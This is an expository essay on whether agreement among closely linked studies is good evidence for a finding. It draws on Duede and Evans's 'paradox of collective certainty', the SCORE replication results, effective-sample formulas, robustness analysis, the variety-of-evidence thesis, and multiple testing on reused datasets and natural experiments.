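# How close collaboration and shared data affect the independence and robustness of research findings

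## The argument that closeness weakens shared findings

Scientists rarely accept a finding on the strength of one study. They become more confident in it when other researchers ask the same question and get the same answer. How much more confident they should be depends on how independently those researchers worked. Researchers who used the same data, learned the same methods and write papers together may also have made the same mistakes. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), the philosopher Eamon Duede and the sociologist James Evans argue that as scientists work more closely together, their agreement becomes weaker evidence for a finding, even as they grow more confident in it.

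In a hypothetical case, ten papers report that students who do five minutes of slow breathing before an exam get higher marks. The papers come from four laboratories whose heads trained under one professor and whose students move between them. All ten analyze the same dataset, the exam records of 2,000 students at one university, which the laboratories collected together under one protocol. One paper looks at mathematics marks, another at anxious students, another at first-years. Nobody noticed that the protocol sent the breathing group to a small quiet room, where they stayed for the exam, while everyone else sat in a noisy hall. The room might account for the whole effect. If it does, all ten papers are wrong for the same reason.

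The quiet room is an example of a shared error, which is a mistake or bias that enters several studies at once through common data, methods, instruments, authors or assumptions. Studies are independent when their possible errors have no common cause, so a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in another. By that standard, the ten breathing papers are much closer to one independent study than to ten.

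Researchers can check such a claim in several ways, but not all of them could reveal the effect of the quiet room. Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the same data with the same methods. The National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) describes the same idea in computational terms, specifying the same code and conditions of analysis. An outsider who runs the laboratories' code on their exam records will get the published number, which still includes any effect of the room. Replication means testing the claim again with new data and similar methods. If a fifth laboratory recruits new students in another city, whether it exposes the flaw depends on how closely it copies the protocol. If it copies the seating as well as the breathing script, the effect will probably come back. Conceptual replication means testing the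 same claim with different data and different methods. For example, researchers could test the breathing exercise on musicians who all wait in the same corridor before an audition, with a jury that does not know who did the exercise. If the quiet room caused the whole effect, the effect will not appear in this test.

In the sense Duede and Evans need, a robust finding holds up when researchers change the methods, the data, the settings and the investigators. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses "robustness" more narrowly, to refer only to trying other justifiable analyses on the same data. The breathing claim could be robust in that narrow sense and still be false, because the quiet room affects every reasonable analysis of those 2,000 records.

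Conceptual replication has its own weakness. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, so agreement has to raise confidence in the claim and disagreement has to lower it. They argue that in many studies called conceptual replications, only agreement counts as evidence. The four laboratories count an eleventh success if the musicians play better, but if they don't, the laboratories can answer that auditions are not exams and keep the claim as it was. A community that interprets results this way can accumulate confirmations without ever putting its claim at risk. Changing the method is therefore not enough, and researchers also have to commit beforehand to what a failure would mean.

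### Five premises

Duede and Evans do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into five:

1. Agreement between studies counts for more the less the studies share errors.
2. Sharing data, methods and people makes errors shared.
3. The same sharing raises researchers' trust in one another, so their confidence does not fall as it should.
4. Claims that close communities agree on therefore hold up less often outside those communities.
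5. Closeness also narrows what a community discovers.

Premise 1 is the oldest part of the argument. The philosopher William Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for agreement that looks robust only because people wrongly assumed the studies were independent. Duede and Evans add an explanation of how a field can get into that position without anyone behaving badly. A field exists only if its members agree on which problems matter, which data are acceptable and what counts as a good enough argument. Newcomers learn these standards from teachers and by imitating admired papers. Much of what they learn is tacit skill, which nobody has written down. As late as 1975, nobody had managed to build a TEA laser without help from people who had built one before. A result that repeats under conditions like these may do so because of the laboratory's equipment, habits and staff, and may have little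 to do with the phenomenon.

Premise 3 is about psychology. Duede and Evans point out that researchers seldom confirm a finding by accident. They usually set out to confirm it because they work nearby, know the people and understand the method. Most checks of a claim therefore come from the researchers least able to test it independently, yet each success still feels like new evidence. This is plausible, but Duede and Evans base the argument on the sociology and philosophy of trust. They do not measure how confident scientists are, whether in close communities or scattered ones.

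The argument depends most on evidence for premise 4, which does not quite follow from the first three premises. If the ten linked papers provide only as much evidence as one, the breathing claim is about as likely to hold up as any claim with a single supporting paper, which is less likely than a reader would expect from ten. A fair test has to compare claims with equal numbers of supporting papers, some from close communities and some from scattered ones. For this evidence, Duede and Evans rely on earlier statistical work that Evans wrote with other colleagues, including a study of published claims about drugs and genes.

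Duede and Evans write that closeness makes replication less likely, but elsewhere that findings in a homogeneous field become more likely to replicate. These claims can both be true, because replication with similar methods gets easier inside the field while conceptual replication gets harder. But Duede and Evans define reproducibility and replicability separately and then use the two words interchangeably. This can mislead readers, who have to work out each time which kind of check is meant.

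Failures outside the community are also hard to interpret, since a claim that fails there may be false or may be true under narrower conditions than anyone had realized. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize in 1936. Loewi showed in frogs that the vagus nerve releases a substance that slows the heart, which suggested that nerves signal by chemistry. He was right, but later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed until it emerged that the season mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the effect is far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. Duede and Evans's criticism still applies to cases like this, because it covers results that hold only under the conditions that produced them. A method that works only in one community's laboratories is a poor basis for a general claim, even if nobody made a mistake. But a lower success rate outside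 close communities would not by itself show that those communities believe more falsehoods.

Premise 5 concerns discovery, and it could be true even if premise 4 were not. Evans (2019), in a conference talk titled *The social limits of scientific certainty*, had already made both claims: centralized networks of scientists lower the truth value of what they are jointly certain of, and scientists who cluster together slow discovery. The 2024 paper supplies a mechanism for premise 5. People who invent a method try it first on the problems that suit it best, so later users get less and less out of it, while the field goes on teaching it as the standard. In early artificial intelligence, for example, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules did well at chess and theorem proving, and those successes drew money and interest away from neural networks for decades. The programs then failed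 to scale beyond such tidy problems. This example supports premise 5 but does little to support premise 4, because the early programs did prove theorems, and what the field lost was time it could have spent on neural networks.

### Why closeness is hard to give up

Duede and Evans speak of a paradox because they think science cannot avoid the harms of sharing by sharing less. A scientist has two kinds of grounds for believing a colleague's result. The direct kind is understanding the colleague's methods and materials, and the indirect kind is knowing the colleague's reputation and where the data came from. Both come from closeness, and without either there is no basis for trust. Modern research cannot run without trust, because no member of a large team has the expertise to judge every step that went into the result. Closeness therefore lets scientists trust one another's results but also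 removes the check on whether that trust is justified.

Some psychologists draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. *Kinds of Replication* (2022) describes a long dispute in which defenders of conceptual replication maintain that repeating an experiment properly takes specialist expertise, and that reformers underrate it. One of them, Baumeister, says it takes "years of specialized training". If that is right, a failed replication by outsiders may mainly reflect their lack of skill. The position is also very convenient for a close community, because it disqualifies most of the people who might find problems with its findings. The TEA laser suggests that the point about skill is sometimes correct, but an onlooker can't tell from the dispute when it is.

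"Paradox" may be too strong a word. Duede and Evans also call the situation a trade-off, and some balances in a trade-off are better than others. Their argument is weakest where it moves from trust between researchers to similarity between their studies. The indirect grounds for trust they describe, reputation and known provenance, can reach across fields. A chemist can rely on a physicist's good name without adopting the physicist's instruments or assumptions. To the extent that trust can form this way, a community can have a good deal of it and still keep its studies fairly independent. Duede and Evans seem to allow for this, since they end with proposals for keeping approaches diverse, such as a competition policy for research funding.

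### How often findings replicate

The broadest recent figures come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning they gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original (55.1% if each claim counts separately). The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

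The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% of papers, depending on which of 13 measures was used. The lowest figure comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval, so a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure. The highest comes from pooling the original result with the new one and testing whether the combined result is significant. Every original result in the sample was positive, so pooling favors the original claim, and Tyner and colleagues say that such a test is not independent of the original evidence. For the same reason, they excluded from their main results 27 further replications that had mixed new data with the original data.

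The 49.3% does not confirm Duede and Evans, because Tyner and colleagues did not test whether papers from close communities fared worse. Some of the shrinkage was to be expected, since they picked only positive results to replicate. The familiar explanations for failure (journals prefer positive results, samples are small, researchers try several analyses and report the best one) also apply just as well to a scientist who works alone. In a starker case that Nosek and Errington mention, more than 1,000 articles had investigated 18 hypotheses linking particular genes to depression before a review in large samples found no support for any of them. The articles were clearly much weaker evidence than their number suggested, but the number alone does not show how much of that weakness came from sharing and how much from small samples and selective publication.

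Successful replications also need careful interpretation. The SCORE teams used the original materials where they could get them, and at least one original author reviewed each replication plan if willing. This makes for a fair test of the original claim, but it can also carry a flaw in the original design into the replication. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share confounds or faulty measures, so people may misinterpret a result even when it replicates. They think the problem to solve is overconfidence more than failure to replicate, which is close to what premise 3 predicts.

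### What collaboration does for accuracy

The best reply to Duede and Evans starts from the familiar fact that colleagues catch one another's mistakes and a team has skills that none of its members has alone. In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) tested a version of this idea, which they call mutual control. They collected 3,042 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results on one question) from all disciplines and used 1,910 of them, with more than 33,000 individual results, in their main analysis. Within each meta-analysis, they looked at which kinds of study tended to report inflated effects. Larger teams tended to inflate effects less, while teams spread over more countries relative to their size tended to inflate them more. Greater geographic distance between authors was associated with less inflation, but that result did not hold in any of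 the robustness tests. These results suggest that working closely together protects against inflated findings and that isolation makes them more likely.

Fanelli and colleagues compare each study with the others on the same question, so their method can detect a study that strays from the rest but not an error common to all of them, which is the kind that concerns Duede and Evans. The ten breathing papers, for example, would look unremarkable because the same quiet room inflated all their results. Fanelli and colleagues have good evidence that collaboration reduces the errors one team makes and another does not, but their evidence doesn't show whether collaboration reduces the errors that every team makes.

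It is also unclear how much co-authors check each other's numbers. Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, ran an automatic check on articles from six leading psychology journals and found that 63% contained at least one p-value that did not match the test it came from. They also asked authors who had done and checked the statistics. They expected fewer errors where two or more people had shared the work, but found no such association in the 210 articles for which they had both the check results and the authors' answers. Perhaps larger teams do better because they bring more expertise or bigger samples, rather than because co-authors check the numbers.

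The evidence for open data is stronger. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers reproduced results at least approximately for 91% of the papers that had shared both data and code, compared with 38% of those whose datasets they had to rebuild from public sources. Sharing may not explain the whole gap, since researchers who share more may also be more careful. But a checker with the original files can at least see what the authors did. Duede and Evans respond that open datasets and code can become the standard for a whole field and crowd out alternatives that start more slowly.

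That answer and the 91% are compatible because they concern different errors. Collaboration and openness help remove errors specific to a paper, but errors that authors share carry over between linked papers. A field's papers can therefore improve over time while agreement among them becomes weaker evidence. Whether the field's conclusions become more or less reliable depends on which kind of error was causing more damage.

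## Independence: when agreement between studies counts as evidence

Premise 1 of the argument is that agreement between studies is stronger evidence when the studies share fewer errors. Most scientists would accept this without proof. It is nearly right, but we need a more precise idea of independence than the everyday one to work out how much sharing weakens the evidence and where the premise fails.

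Independence can't mean that the result of one study tells a reader nothing about the result of another, because two studies that both detect the truth will tend to agree. Suppose a study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if a claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a reader gives the claim even odds. Before seeing any results, the reader should expect a positive from the second study with probability 50%. After a positive from the first, the claim looks more likely, so the figure rises to 68%. Nothing is wrong with these two studies. The link between them runs entirely through the truth of the claim, and it would vanish for someone who already knew the truth. That person would expect a positive from the second study with probability 80% (or 20%, if the claim is false) whatever the first study had found. This is conditional independence:

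P(both positive | claim true) = P(first positive | claim true) × P(second positive | claim true)

The same equation must hold with "claim false" in place of "claim true", but the quiet room makes it fail. Someone who knew for certain that slow breathing does nothing would still expect a positive result for anxious students after seeing one for mathematics marks, because the first result would be some evidence that something else in those exam records raises marks.

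Studies are not independent just because they differ. The ten breathing papers look at different subjects and different students, but none of those differences affects the room. A laboratory that copied the rest of the protocol but seated everyone in one hall would have removed the error that mattered. Contact between researchers can spread errors, but it is a poor measure of whether they have spread. Two people who have never met may use the same badly calibrated brand of thermometer, and colleagues who have lunch together every day may measure a quantity with instruments that fail for unrelated reasons.

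### What ten linked studies are worth

The cost of shared error is easiest to calculate when studies produce numbers. Suppose *n* studies each estimate how many marks slow breathing adds. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. All the errors have the same variance, *v*, and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the average estimate is the sum of the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

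*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With uncorrelated errors, the average of *m* studies would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of studies, which is the number of fully independent studies that would carry as much information:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten studies with *r* = 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 3.26. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 at this correlation. If each study's error has a part common to all the studies and a part of its own, *r* is the common part's share of the variance. The limit exists because averaging cancels the separate parts but leaves the common part unchanged.

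By this formula, adding ninety more linked studies to the first ten raises the effective number by less than 0.6. Adding one study that shares no error with them raises it by 1, to 3.7, provided that readers give the new study more weight than any one of the ten. The formula also works when the correlations differ, as long as the variances are the same and readers take a simple average. In that case, *r* is the mean correlation over all the pairs.

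Good evidence can have a low effective number, because that number is measured relative to independent studies of the same quality. Suppose 30% of the error variance is common to all ten studies and the rest is sampling noise. If every laboratory doubles its number of participants, the variance from sampling noise halves and the common variance stays the same, so *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.46 and the effective number falls from 2.7 to 1.9. But each study is now more accurate, and so is the average estimate, whose variance has dropped by about a tenth.

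A bigger difficulty is that *r* describes errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true answer. Researchers have to estimate *r* from what they can see, such as shared authors or methods, but two papers may overlap a great deal in ways that don't affect the result.

### When unanimity is a bad sign

The formula treats *r* as known, but a reader of the breathing papers does not know whether the studies share a flaw. Their agreement gives her some evidence about whether they do.

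Each study described at the start has a 0.8 probability of a positive result if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one positive multiplies the odds on the claim by 4. Five independent positives multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a common flaw that makes every study positive whether or not the claim is true. The probability of five positives is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8⁵ = 0.462 if the claim is true and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.200 if it is false, so together they multiply the odds by only 2.3.

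| Positive studies, with no negatives | Odds multiplied by, if no flaw is possible | If each study has its own separate 20% chance of the flaw | If there is a 20% chance of one flaw in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 69 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,784 | 1.4 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the studies share the flaw. The chance that any single study has it is the same in both. If the flaws are separate, five positive results are still strong evidence. If the flaw is shared, the evidence is strongest after two positive results and then weakens, until five are slightly weaker evidence than one. This happens because the later positive results are mostly evidence of the flaw. A reader who began at even odds would think the shared flaw 20% likely before seeing any results and 60% likely after five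 positive ones.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this pattern in general and shows that a rare hidden failure is enough to produce it, if the failure changes how every measurement responds. In one example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot dug up in Britain was made there or in Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time, so they repeat the test. But 1% of pots come from makers in either country who added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five straight positives, then falls back toward 50% as the run continues. An ordinary British pot gives ten positives in a row only 3% of the time, whereas a pot with the added element does so 35% of the time. A long enough run of positives therefore suggests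 that the element was added, in which case the test can't show where the pot was made.

Another example uses figures from studies of eyewitnesses, who picked out the guilty person about half the time and, by Gunn and colleagues' estimate, an innocent suspect 13% of the time. If 1% of police line-ups steer witnesses toward the suspect, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty. They admit that their model of the court is rough, since judges talk to one another.

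Two conditions limit how far this carries over to science. First, flawed studies must be more likely than sound ones to agree unanimously. Where measurements are so precise that sound studies almost always agree, unanimity is no cause for suspicion. In the table, five sound studies of a true claim all come out positive only a third of the time, so unanimity is odd even when the claim is right. Journals that print only positive results can also make sound studies look unanimous, and a reader should treat that possibility as another common flaw. Second, the flaw must make the studies useless, not just weaker. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the test still carried a little information about the altered pots, confidence would dip and then climb again as results accumulated.

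### Robustness, real and illusory

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave the standard account of the positive side of this idea. He describes a procedure he finds throughout science, in which researchers derive, identify or measure something in several independent ways and look for what stays the same across them. They then work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and try to explain where it breaks down.

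Wimsatt's argument for the procedure comes from engineering. If each of *m* independent routes to a result has probability *p* of failing, the probability that they all fail is *p*ᵐ. Three routes that each fail 10% of the time all fail together only once in a thousand times. A long chain of reasoning becomes less reliable with each added step, because every step has to hold. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of error, the whole argument is sound only about 35% of the time. Wimsatt concludes that fallible people should prefer many short, separate arguments to one long one. He also suggests that this explains why scientific theories survive the contradictions most of them contain, since the effects of a failed assumption spread to the results that depend on it but stop at any result that has other support.

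The classic example of agreement succeeding as evidence is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, notes that Perrin could cite thirteen distinct ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. They drew on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. A mistake in the theory of viscosity gives no reason to expect a matching mistake about the color of the sky. It also helped that the methods produced numbers, because two faulty methods will seldom arrive by accident at the same 24-digit quantity, whereas accidental agreement is common when the only possible results are yes and no. All thirteen calculations assumed that molecules exist, which was the claim being tested. Their agreement still supported that claim, because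 if molecules did not exist there would have been no reason to expect the results to match.

Wimsatt's cautionary example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favor traits because they help whole groups of organisms survive and multiply. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection. The models made different simplifying assumptions, and nearly all implied that group selection could matter only in very unusual conditions. But in Wade's experiments on flour beetles, selection between groups could overwhelm opposing selection between individuals over a wide range of conditions. When he went back to the models, he found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. The assumptions were biologically unrealistic, and each one on its own made group selection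 look weaker. One, for example, was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups.

Laboratory experiments on beetles don't show how much group selection matters in nature. The twelve models don't either, because their common assumptions would have pushed them toward the same answer whether or not it was true. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection and others were skeptical, so neither a shared opinion nor loyalty to a colleague explains the agreement. Wimsatt blames the field's common habit of seeing a group as nothing more than a collection of individuals. He warns that such failures of independence can escape even the best investigators for a long time. The case supports premise 1 but complicates the rest of Duede and Evans's argument, because the modelers shared errors without the close ties that are supposed to spread them.

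### Cases where varied evidence confirms less

The general rule, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. But Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found conditions under which the thesis is false.

In their model, a hypothesis makes some observable consequence more likely, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. A reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whether or not the consequence holds. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the consequence has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and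 10% if it is false. Two positive reports then raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80% if they come from one instrument, but only to 77% if they come from two separate instruments.

The uniform evidence gives stronger support because two positives from the same instrument also suggest that the instrument is reliable. An unreliable instrument would give two positives only 4% of the time, so after two positives the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 76%. With separate instruments, the probability for each rises to only 46%.

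The effect is small and occurs only under unusual conditions. Bovens and Hartmann prove that, when both reports concern the same consequence, reports from one instrument give stronger support than reports from two only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than one half, where *r* is now the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. The instrument must therefore be more likely to be unreliable than reliable, and an unreliable instrument must usually give a negative report. Few researchers would base a claim on an instrument they thought was probably unreliable.

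*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* points out that, oddly, matching reports from the same instrument never become too good to be true in this model, however many there are. A reliable instrument in the model makes no mistakes, so a perfect run always counts in its favor. In the Roman pot example, even a working test can err, and a faulty one pushes results in one direction, so a long run of identical results raises suspicion. The quiet room example is much closer to the Roman pot example, because the room raises marks every time.

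Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, changed the model in this way. He replaced the unreliable source that answers at random with one biased in a fixed direction, and the thesis held again for comparisons between fully shared and fully separate sources. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then distinguished two kinds of variety. Sources can have unrelated reasons for being wrong, or they can test different consequences of the hypothesis. For the first kind, which premise 1 concerns, they proved that two positive results from fully independent sources always confirm the hypothesis more than two from fully shared ones.

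The second kind is less dependable. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it at 79%, but one about a different consequence lowers it to 67%. Each consequence is rare even when the hypothesis is true, so both are unlikely to hold, and a source biased toward saying yes becomes the more likely explanation. A community that keeps confirming new predictions with one favorite method may be in this position, with its evidence looking more varied as the method becomes less credible.

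Sources can also share only some of their reasons for being wrong. For such sources, Claveau and Grenier conclude from numerical searches, without a proof, that a little more independence can weaken confirmation even when the sources are very reliable. This result is more awkward for premise 1, but their formula for partial sharing breaks down in the region where they find the most striking cases. The formula assigns a probability to each combination of states that two sources can be in, such as both sound, or one sound and the other biased. Suppose sources are 90% likely to be reliable and, when biased, lean toward a positive only 1% of the time. Halfway between full sharing and full independence, the formula then gives a probability of about −0.01 that the first source is sound and the second is positively biased. Probabilities can't be negative, so the reversals in that region don't give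 good reason to doubt the premise. This objection does not rule out all reversals among sources that are probably unreliable.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. That seems fair, though the exceptions may be fewer than they think. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a model in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not completely predictable. In this model, the thesis fails in a considerably smaller range of cases.

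### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks the whole debate is wrong to equate variety with independence, because many textbook examples of robustness involve experiments that are far from independent. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from the pollen of one plant jittering in water. To test whether their unusual size and shape explained the motion, he tried the pollen of other plants, which jittered too. He then tried powdered minerals, in case the cause was some life force in organic matter, and they also jittered. These experiments had almost everything in common, including the water and the way Brown suspended the particles, so if one was misleading, the next probably was as well. Perrin was nevertheless right to rely on them when he argued that the motion comes from the liquid itself.

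On Schupbach's account, a new experiment adds support when the favored explanation predicts one result and a rival that has not yet been ruled out predicts the opposite. How different the experiment is in other respects hardly matters. How much support it adds depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was and how well it had fitted the earlier results. Explanations can be rivals even if they are compatible. Slow breathing and a quiet room could both raise marks, but for someone who accepts that the room explains the ten results, those results give no further reason to credit the breathing.

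In the breathing example, suppose that after ten papers a careful reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the breathing exercise explains the results, a 50% chance that the room does, and a 20% chance that something else does. An eleventh paper from the same protocol is almost certain to be positive if either the exercise or the room is responsible, and has, say, an even chance of being positive otherwise. A positive result would raise the probability of the breathing explanation from 30% to 33%. Testing musicians who all wait in the same corridor is almost certain to give a positive result if the exercise is responsible and a negative one if the room is. If the chance under other explanations is again even, a positive result would raise the probability from 30% to 75%.

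Schupbach's account improves on counting differences, and it fits premise 1 better than his criticism of independence suggests. A shared error is a rival explanation of why several studies agree, and a study is independent if that rival explanation does not predict its success. Researchers can also use his account to decide which difference to introduce next, which they cannot do with a correlation. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the rival explanation first, and nobody had noticed the quiet room. A study that differs from earlier ones in many ways may avoid errors that nobody has listed, which is a good reason to value broad variety even when a narrower test would deal with every known objection.

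Neither account works as well for theoretical models as for experiments. A model's result follows from its assumptions, so agreement between models adds no new observation of the world. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot have the probabilistic independence that one prominent defense of their agreement requires. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this and grants that a result many models imply may still be false, but maintains that showing the agreement is useful. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses the limits of Schupbach's account for models. The dispute matters most where models replace experiments that nobody can run, as in climate science, where some models also share code.

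### What partly dependent studies still add

Almost no two studies in a field are fully independent, so premise 1 would be of little use if it applied only to studies that were. Wimsatt requires only partial independence, and the effective-number formula shows how much partly independent studies add. At a correlation of 0.3, a second study raises the effective number from 1 to 1.54, a worthwhile gain, but the tenth adds less than 0.06. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, even a repeated report from the same instrument about the same consequence always adds some confirmation.

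This is consistent with the table, even though further positives from linked studies reduce confidence there. The formula describes how accurate an average is when the reader already knows how strongly the errors are correlated. In the table, the reader does not know whether the studies share a flaw, and each further positive makes a shared flaw more likely.

The later studies in the table could still have been informative, because nobody knew their results in advance. Starting from even odds on the claim, there is a 9% chance that the fifth study will be negative after four positives. A negative result would rule out the flaw in the example, which makes every study positive. The five results together would then multiply the odds on the claim by 64, compared with 2.6 for the first four alone and 2.3 if the fifth is also positive. A negative fifth result would therefore leave the claim much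 better supported than a positive one, provided that the community would publish the negative result and take it at face value.

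## Shared data: many papers from one dataset or natural experiment

Premise 2 is that when studies share data, methods and people, they also share errors. Data are the easiest of the three to examine because papers name their sources, so anyone can count how many papers used the same one. Reusing data can mislead readers in two ways, only one of which is strictly shared error.

The ten breathing papers share the error caused by the quiet room, but papers that use the same data can also share an error that arises by chance. Suppose everyone had sat in the same hall, but the random draw had put slightly more of the strong students in the breathing group. The papers on mathematics marks, anxious students and first-years would all tend to overstate the effect, even if nobody made a mistake. A larger sample would reduce the chance error but not the error caused by the room.

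Multiple testing can mislead even when the data have no flaw. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. If researchers run twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only the positive result is published, readers won't know about the other nineteen tests.

The 64% does not depend on sharing, since twenty tests on twenty separate datasets would give the same figure. Tests on one dataset are often correlated, so their false positives tend to cluster, but the average is still one in twenty. Reuse makes multiple testing worse for practical reasons. Once the data exist, another test takes almost no extra work, so researchers test more hypotheses, including less plausible ones. And if the data come from an event that happened only once, a skeptic can't collect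 more.

### Whether tests by different people belong together

By convention, a researcher who runs twenty tests in one paper must correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. Twenty researchers who each run one test on the same data are not expected to make any correction.

In *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) argue that this difference is unjustified. In their example, a researcher tests two relationships in a dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. Correcting for two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025, so only the first result is significant. If the researcher instead publishes the first result along with the data, and another researcher later runs the second test, both results are significant. The data and the tests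 are the same in both cases. If a delay or a change of analyst justified not correcting, a researcher could avoid the correction by waiting or by giving half the tests to a colleague.

To see how much this could matter, Thompson and colleagues used the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans and behavioral measures from about 1,200 people. They tested 182 behavioral measures against the thickness of the cortex in 68 regions, for 12,376 tests in all. When they corrected for all the tests together, two findings remained. They then treated each behavior as a separate paper that corrected only for its own 68 tests. This produced 30 or 44 findings, depending on the correction, and about 30 papers would have had a positive result to report instead of two.

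The extra findings may still be true. A Bonferroni correction for 12,376 tests requires a p-value below about 0.000004, and many real but modest effects would miss that threshold. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have disputed for decades which tests should be corrected together. Their rule of thumb is that tests by different people should be corrected together if they would have been in a single paper. That is reasonable for one behavior and 68 brain regions, but less helpful for a study of memory and a study of smoking that happen to use the same volunteers. Correcting for both together would require stronger evidence for each claim just because other researchers had studied something else in the same people.

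### Reused natural experiments

The case for counting tests together is stronger when every paper studies the effects of the same event. A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that affects some people or firms and not others, in a way that resembles random assignment. Economists use such events to distinguish causation from correlation, but good ones are rare, so researchers reuse them to study new outcomes.

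In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2023) used simulations to estimate how many false positives arise when researchers reuse a natural experiment. They took 293 real variables describing US companies, such as items from their accounts, and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment to the companies. The treatment could not have affected anything, yet about 15 variables, or 5% of the 293, showed an effect in tests at the 5% level. When they simulated laws that different states adopt in different years, more than 23 variables showed an effect, because the standard method for studying such laws gave false positives 8% of the time.

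Heath and colleagues then altered the data to create ten true effects. The tests found all ten, along with about 15 false ones in the randomized design and 22 in the design with state laws, so at least 60% of the discoveries were false. With twenty true effects, the false share fell to 41% and 53%, respectively. These percentages depend mostly on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, which nobody knows in practice. They would be about the same if researchers had tested each hypothesis on its own fresh data, so they reflect the danger of testing many unlikely hypotheses more than any danger specific to sharing data.

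As a remedy, Heath and colleagues propose a threshold for the t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) that rises with each new outcome. The first outcome that anyone tests needs a t-statistic of 1.96, the fifth about 2.5, the twentieth about 3.0 and the 293rd about 3.7. In the simulations, these thresholds removed nearly all the false positives but also missed 16% to 26% of the true effects. They would miss more in a field that studies subtle effects, because Heath and colleagues simulated true effects large enough for an ordinary test to detect reliably.

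They applied the thresholds to two settings that researchers have reused many times. Business combination laws, which US states passed in different years, make hostile takeovers harder. In the Regulation SHO pilot, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about 1,000 stocks from 2005 to 2007.

| Setting | Outcomes tested | Significant by ordinary tests | Significant if the correction limits the chance of any false positive | Significant if the correction limits the expected share of false positives |
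|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business combination laws | 114 | 73 | 28 | 36 |
| Regulation SHO pilot | 434 | 219 | 21 | 26 |

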